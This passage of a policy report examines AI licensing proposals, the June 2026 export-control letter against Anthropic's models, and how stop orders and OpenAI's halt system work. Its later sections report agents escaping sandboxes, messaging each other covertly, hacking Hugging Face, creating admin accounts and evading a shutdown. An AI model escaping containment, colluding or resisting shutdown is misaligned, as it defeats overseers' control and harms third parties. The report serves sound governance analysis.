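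The licence requirement can apply only if export law covers the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the law most clearly covers the weights, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a first. It also notes that the regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify any such item.

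Access to the model must then count as an export. The rules treat a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer who handles the weights probably receives the technology, but an ordinary user never sees them or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a reply as a release of the model.

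The bureau's past statements support the essay. In a 2016 rule it said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. Courts usually give such bills little weight as evidence of what an older law means, but the advisory opinions would be harder for the government to explain.

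The government could reply that access can eventually let a competitor copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can similarly sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation also takes so many questions that it would better justify limiting bulk use than banning every foreign user.

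Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that individual answers could be controlled technology. If Mythos 5 told a foreign user how to build a restricted hacking tool, the company might have exported that information even though the weights never moved. This reading avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted all access to the models, whatever the user asked, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking.

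The regulations also exempt published material. The Harvard essay considers this a plausible defence because Anthropic had already made Fable 5 widely available. The defence is weak if the controlled item is the weights, which were never public, but stronger if access counts as release, because Anthropic would then arguably have released Fable 5 to the world on 9 June. It would help less with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

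Finally, the letter covered citizens of every foreign country, while section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of a few listed countries. The section also covers diversion, so the government could argue that a user in Canada might pass dangerous results to China. But the section refers to "specific exports", and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement.

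On 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was "at least" plausible on its face and that the facts were unclear. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, called the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The legal case for the order was probably strongest for foreign employees who could access the weights, and it was weakest for the ordinary users whose access had prompted the order.

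### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and relied on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

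Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case. It was negotiating with the department that could restore its service, and a lawsuit might have made those talks harder.

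Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided whether the order was lawful, so the department can make the same argument again.

### How the letter performed as a means of control

On a Friday evening, the government stopped a service with hundreds of millions of users, though it owned no shares in the company that ran it. Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, reportedly went to the White House when its researchers found the flaw. Amazon may also have pressed Anthropic privately, but the government got the models withdrawn.

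Anthropic withdrew the models so quickly partly because it could not verify users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept serving Americans, but the jailbreak would then have remained available to any American criminal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply with the letter only by withdrawing the models from everyone. A developer that had prepared for such a letter by checking passports could probably keep much of its business running.

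The letter also did not require Anthropic to admit inspectors or report on its internal use of the models. Foreign employees could not use them without a licence, but American employees could still run them, improve them or use them to develop successors. This kind of control might hardly apply to a dangerous model if its developer never offered it to customers and only Americans worked on it.

As far as is publicly known, no other developer received a similar letter at the time, although Anthropic had said that competing models could do the same things. This added to suspicions about the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the government had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made it easier to tell whether the government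 was acting for safety or political reasons.

The threat still influenced Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The NRC's bulletins to reactor owners are also backed by possible orders, but those orders come with reasons and the offer of a hearing.

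Anthropic also had no published list of repairs to complete before it could resume service. CAISI already tests frontier models, but Hoefer notes that no public standard connects its findings to particular restrictions. The members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

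The department had few better options if officials sincerely believed that Fable 5 was dangerous. There was no AI licensing statute to use, and a new public rule would have taken months. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but doubted that more regulation meant more national security. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to create a statutory process.

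## What would an AI licence cover, and what powers do current proposals give the state?

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 restricted two named models from one company, but a licensing statute would have to define in general terms what needs permission. The Atomic Energy Act attaches its licence to the reactor, which is the source of the danger and a fixed place that inspectors can visit. Frontier AI has no single equivalent, so a legislature would have to decide whether to license the data centre, the company, the training run, the model's release, or some combination of these.

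### Four things a licence could attach to

A data centre is the nearest equivalent to a reactor because it is a large, fixed building that uses a lot of electricity. A licence for it would cover all training and inference done there, whoever the customer is, so it could catch someone running stolen model weights on rented chips. But an owner who rents out chips may know how much computing a customer uses without knowing what it is for. Developers can also divide their work among several sites or use one abroad.

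A licence for the company would cover what a developer does between releases. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argue that much of the risk comes from a developer's activities as a whole, such as how it protects its model weights and uses unreleased models. They would select companies by a measure such as their spending on AI research and development. This would exempt small firms and university groups, and a developer could not avoid regulation by redesigning one model. But this approach would miss a small company that downloads a powerful model's published weights and removes the safeguards.

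Licensing the training run would let the state intervene before a dangerous model exists. But the regulator would have to rely on a forecast, because even the developer does not know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The licence could also miss later improvements, because developers can make a model much more capable by training it further after the main run and by letting it do more computation before answering.

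A release licence is the easiest to administer, because the regulator has a finished model to test and a date by which the developer wants an answer. It does not cover models a company uses only internally, or protect the weights before release. Tests can also miss faults, as when Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release.

### Setting the threshold

Any of these licences needs a threshold so that it doesn't apply to ordinary office computers. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed licensing any facility that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second and any training run that uses more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

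A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100 of them reach the facility threshold. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they run at 40% of their maximum speed, the 100 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, this licensed facility would need 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years, to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which a training run needs a licence. Finishing in 90 days would take about 3,200 chips.

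If the facility licence is meant to catch unlicensed training, the threshold is therefore too low, and the regulator would spend much of its time on universities and ordinary businesses. The threshold makes more sense if the licence is meant to control who can run powerful models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of about 13 such chips, so a facility with 100 could run several copies. Legislators should decide which activity they want to control, then calculate the threshold from that.

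A fixed threshold for computing speed also becomes outdated. Newer chips perform more than twice as many operations per second as the H100, so a facility with fewer than 50 of them would need a licence. Most AI chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so the law has to specify the precision at which speed is measured.

Developers are learning to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 10²⁵ about 27 months later. A computation threshold meant to track dangerous capabilities would then have to fall over time.

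The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning. The Commerce Department could raise this number to exempt developers whose models no longer count as advanced, but Congress would have to lower it if smaller training runs began to produce dangerous models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its threshold in money instead, covering AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its maximum speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. As prices fall, the same sum buys more, so the threshold measured in operations rises. A model could drop out of the definition as it ages, unless the government uses prices from the date of training.

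### Proposals since 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the idea to wide attention on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke licences where necessary. That July, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. It had three parts: safety standards; registration and reporting, so that regulators could see what developers were doing; and a means of enforcement, which could include requiring a licence to develop or deploy a frontier model.

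They gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation might fail: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly. These are arguments for regulating models before release.

Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the 2023 hearing, published their licensing framework that September. *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a Senate proposal from the same Congress, would have put that office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate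 committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

### The FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. The July text requires licences for the independent organisations that would assess AI companies, but developers only have to register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The Commerce Department cannot reject an application on safety grounds. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day.

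The bill's duties depend on the size of the developer:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register, follow a published safety framework, and have it audited every year |
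| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess its safety continuously |

The framework, audit and evaluator requirements apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a company could spend $20 billion on research, sell nothing and avoid all three. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could still order it to stop.

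A very large developer must give its evaluator access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those for models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the evaluator reports to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. If it recommends changes, the company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. But the bill does not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendations.

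The risk of losing its own licence gives the evaluator a reason to be strict. This can happen if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected and it failed to warn of the problem. But the evaluator also has commercial reasons to be lenient, because the company chooses it, whereas nuclear operators cannot choose their NRC inspectors. A very large developer has up to a year to hire an evaluator after the department first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. If the department never licensed any, the duty would never begin.

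### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that the model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to result from one of a few causes, such as help with weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or the model's escape from human control.

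The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too imminent. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing the department would have to show "adequate evidence", the standard that NRC staff must also meet when a licensee challenges an immediate shutdown order.

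A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with new findings. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it generally cannot challenge a provisional order before a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds. It could therefore lose about six weeks of business before a judge looks at the evidence.

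The court can overturn a final order only if the order is unlawful or unreasonable. The order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did neither. The order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. Defying an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison.

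The act would be the government's only means of restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could probably still issue another export-control letter by citing a different ground, such as the risk of the model reaching a foreign military.

### The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off individual users and shut the whole system down. This is a mandated capability, like those in telecom interception laws, rather than a licence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules through CISA, its cybersecurity agency.

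DHS could order a shutdown or a lesser measure after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer did not intend. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

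DHS must check that a company has obeyed an order, by on-site inspection if necessary, and it can subpoena documents and witnesses. But it would have no inspectors at the company before issuing an order, so it would be less likely to discover the incident that justifies the order. Companies have 15 days to report incidents themselves.

The definitions may also miss the kind of incident that made the bill urgent. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, days before the bill was introduced, an OpenAI system that included an unreleased model broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation of the system's hacking abilities. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and it applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from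 technology they offer to others. A lawyer could argue that either provision excludes an unreleased model under test. DHS could probably close the second gap, because it must update by rule which companies and technologies the bill covers.

### Who has to persuade whom

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could block a model, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

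According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft's thresholds for harm are close to the FRONTIER Act's, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But evaluators would register without needing a licence, and the department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

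There is a reasonable case for involving a judge early, since the government restricted Anthropic's models in June without a hearing or published evidence. But judges have little experience of assessing AI models, and a court that starts from scratch may need weeks to hear experts. As a compromise, the department could act first but have to prove its case to a court soon afterwards. Anthropic has called the draft's provisions overriding state laws "not precise enough" and said it will rewrite them.

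If a developer needs approval before releasing a model, it must convince the regulator. Until it does, the model stays unreleased, just as a British reactor stays idle at a hold point, so delay favours the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act or Anthropic's draft, a model remains available unless the government acts, which means delay favours the developer.

### Bills that would require approval

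Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for model releases. Developers of advanced models would need approval before each release, and independent organisations would evaluate the models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Because the approval applies to releases, it would not on its own cover a model that the developer keeps in-house.

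The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models against government safety standards before both internal use and release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources it devotes to developing them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No nuclear regulator needs a comparable power, because a reactor does not help design a more powerful one. The Secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

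H.R. 10538, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the department would have complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The department could also adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as technology changed.

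*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This definition might cover some existing models, depending on how the department interpreted "broad". The bill would also ban certain precursor traits, such as the ability to deceive people. Researchers have seen models deceive people in tests, so a strict reading could prohibit products already on sale.

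Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill, which looked close to introduction in early September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not agreed on how strong that power should be or who would test the models.

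| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | Sanders–Casar bill | Anthropic's draft | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | Developing or releasing advanced AI | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release of an unsafe model |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | DHS | New AI department | Federal court | Government, details unsettled |
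| Burden of proof | Department must show "adequate evidence" | DHS must determine that an incident occurred | Developer must obtain approval | Department must persuade the court | Unsettled |
| Court review | After a final order, with deference to the Secretary | Appeals court, within 60 days | By default, the general rules for agency decisions | Court decides first, without deference | Company can challenge a block |
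| Inspection | Licensed private evaluators | DHS, after an order | Department, with full access | Registered private evaluators | Disputed |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Contempt of court | Unsettled |
| Status | In committee; Trahan has since revised it | In committee | Introduced in the House | Not introduced; partial rewrite promised | No text published by 14 September |

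LegiScan lists the July FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk lists the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) as in committee. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues name the revised bill, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as the three serious frontier bills as of 4 December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats take control.

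### What Europe and China already require

The European Union has no licence for AI models, but its AI Act gives the European Commission several of the powers a licence would. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold as technology develops.

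Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not reach copies of a model whose weights are already public.

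China controls the public release of generative AI. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the authorities to accept it before they launch, so it works much like a permit. Regulators can order a company to correct or suspend its service.

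The Chinese tests deal mainly with content. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and check that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. Among other things, an acceptable answer does not undermine state power. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous system in internal use. They show that a state can review many AI services before release, but they provide little evidence about whether it could judge catastrophic risk.

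### The White House Accord and evaluators inside companies

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what needs auditing. The Accord is not a statute, and a company that missed the deadline would not lose any legal permission to operate.

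Some evaluators already work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit research group, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

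METR's early work suggests that this access is useful. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. A regulator would still need to see that evidence, even though there may be good reason to keep it from competitors. The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department access to a licensed evaluator's unredacted report and supporting material.

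### Which of the six powers each arrangement contains

| | Set conditions | Demand information | Inspect | Change conditions | Order a stop | End the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | Yes | Through private evaluators | Yes | For imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators' licences only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly shutdown capability | Yes | After an order | Yes | After an incident | No |
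| Anthropic's draft | In the statute only | Some reports | Through private evaluators | Only Congress | Through a court | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Of models | Partly | Yes | No |
| Chinese rules | Yes | Yes | Assessment before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company obtained its filing by deception |
| White House Accord | By agreement | By agreement | Through company-hired auditors | By agreement | No | No |
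| METR at Anthropic | No | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No |

The MONITOR Act would let the government set conditions on a release or block it, and private evaluators would carry out the inspections. The SAFE AI Act would add government inspectors and conditions on development.

Under most of these arrangements, the state could not withdraw a company's permission to develop frontier models, because the company does not need permission. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model and require the company to fix it, but could not declare the company unfit to build the next one. Even the MONITOR Act's approval applies to a model rather than to the company, so a developer that failed to get it could keep its staff and chips and start another training run. A company licence would let a regulator act on a record of repeated failures, as the FCC did when it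 found that it could no longer trust China Telecom.

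## Would a shutdown order work as well on an AI developer as on a reactor?

A regulator could probably get an AI model withdrawn from public use as quickly as it could get a reactor shut down, but it would struggle to confirm that nobody was still running the model. A reactor is in one place, whereas a model's weights are a file, and a developer may keep many copies and use them for several purposes at once.

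### What remains after a reactor stops

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by dropping control rods into the core. The used fuel still contains unstable atoms, though, which keep giving off heat as they decay. In a core that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, this decay heat is about 200 megawatts immediately after shutdown, 45 after an hour and 13 after a day. Even 13 megawatts would boil away roughly 500 tonnes of water a day, so operators have to keep cooling the fuel.

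A reactor still needs power, water and trained staff after it shuts down, and its licence continues to require them. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi had shut down automatically before the tsunami cut off their cooling. An inspector can confirm a shutdown from the neutron detectors in the core and the electricity meter, and nobody can remove the fuel unnoticed.

Unlike a reactor, which still produces decay heat after shutdown, an AI model does nothing once every computer running it stops. Developers save their progress regularly during training, so they can usually pause a run and resume it later with little loss. The remaining danger is that someone will run the stored weights again, or that the model has already done something with lasting effects, such as stealing a password.

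### Four kinds of AI stop order

A regulator could order a developer to stop four different things:

| Order | What ends | What remains | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | The model stops improving | The latest saved weights, the data and the training code | Read the job records and see whether the chips use less power |
| Stop public service | Customers lose access | The weights, and the developer's own use of them | Try to use the model, both directly and through cloud companies that resell it |
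| Stop internal use | Staff and automated systems can no longer run the model | The weights, and anything the model has already built or changed | Examine records of every job on the developer's chips |
| Secure or delete weights | Nobody can run the copies that the developer has locked or erased | Missed, stolen or published copies, and the ability to train a similar model | Compare a list of copies with storage and access records |

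Power use is a good check on whether a developer has stopped training only if the chips go idle. If the developer gives them other work, power use hardly changes, and the inspector has to find out what the new work is. The regulator also has to define the training it wants stopped. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it continued with smaller runs to test its safeguards. That was reasonable, but under a loosely worded order a developer could continue much of the forbidden work in smaller runs.

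An AI developer's service to the public is the easiest part of its work to stop. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours in June 2026, and any customer could see that they were gone. OpenAI runs its public services on a more centralised system than its research and can already take a model offline on that system, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report.

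Stopping internal use would disrupt the developer more. OpenAI's employees test new models in their ordinary work before release. At that stage a model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

An order to stop all internal use of AI could also remove a safeguard. OpenAI uses AI systems to monitor its other models, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work. Switching off the monitors would be like cutting the power to a shut reactor's cooling pumps. The regulator would have to exempt the systems that keep the developer's other work safe.

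Deleting weights is permanent and destroys evidence, since investigators may need to run the model again to find out why it misbehaved. It usually makes more sense to lock the weights away first and decide about deletion later, although someone could still steal them.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop some of its models in a hurry. It had been testing their hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to use the internet or contact the other agents.

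They did both through a shared server that supplied software packages, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. Agents stuck on an exercise began looking for the answers elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of these agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

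| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the shared server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the server |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server. Agents restore their message board and internet access the same day |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
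| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all jobs using this family of models and locked the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the main model, and to models derived from it |
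| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family and shuts it down |

OpenAI's first response failed because managers resumed the tests too early, without removing the cause. The company treated the crash as an ordinary security problem, blocked one route that the agents had used and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The managers in charge did not know that the board existed, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

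The second response took ten days to get from the first alert to the last known version of the model. An inspector who had accepted the staff's report of 23 July would have missed a version that was still in use. That version was lightly used, so the mistake probably mattered little here, but it shows how hard it is for a developer to find every copy of its own model, even with senior management watching.

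Stopping the model responsible would not have been enough either. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using signing keys that earlier agents had left on the shared server, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and rebuild the affected computer cluster. A stop order for a model that has broken into other systems would need to require the developer to clean up, much as a reactor operator must keep cooling the fuel after a shutdown.

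### OpenAI's two pauses and its halt system

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

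A second pause followed in September. On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline, and asked an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

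This time OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. It had teams of agents try to break out of the sandboxes, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. It abandoned the run that had got online and planned to start another.

In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it covers every job that runs a model on the company's research infrastructure and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It works like this:

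1. A monitor or an employee decides to stop a job and sends the job's identification number to the central system.
2. The job soon asks for more output from the model, as it must do constantly to keep working.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, finds that it does not, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software briefly stores earlier permissions before checking again. The stop works even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. 凤凰网 reports that if the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it. Many reactors follow the same principle, using electromagnets to hold up the control rods so that they drop into the core if the power fails.

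The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. In July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for eight days before OpenAI's alert, so a faster switch would have made little difference. In September the alert came quickly, but the switch was the problem. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the job if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic when its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

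OpenAI chose to make both pauses and decided what they covered, what to repair and when to restart. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training for more than a week and survive commercially. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to an order it disagreed with.

### Copies, theft and computing abroad

The best argument that AI is harder to stop than a reactor is that a thief can copy the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An order to the developer has no effect on a stolen copy or on published weights.

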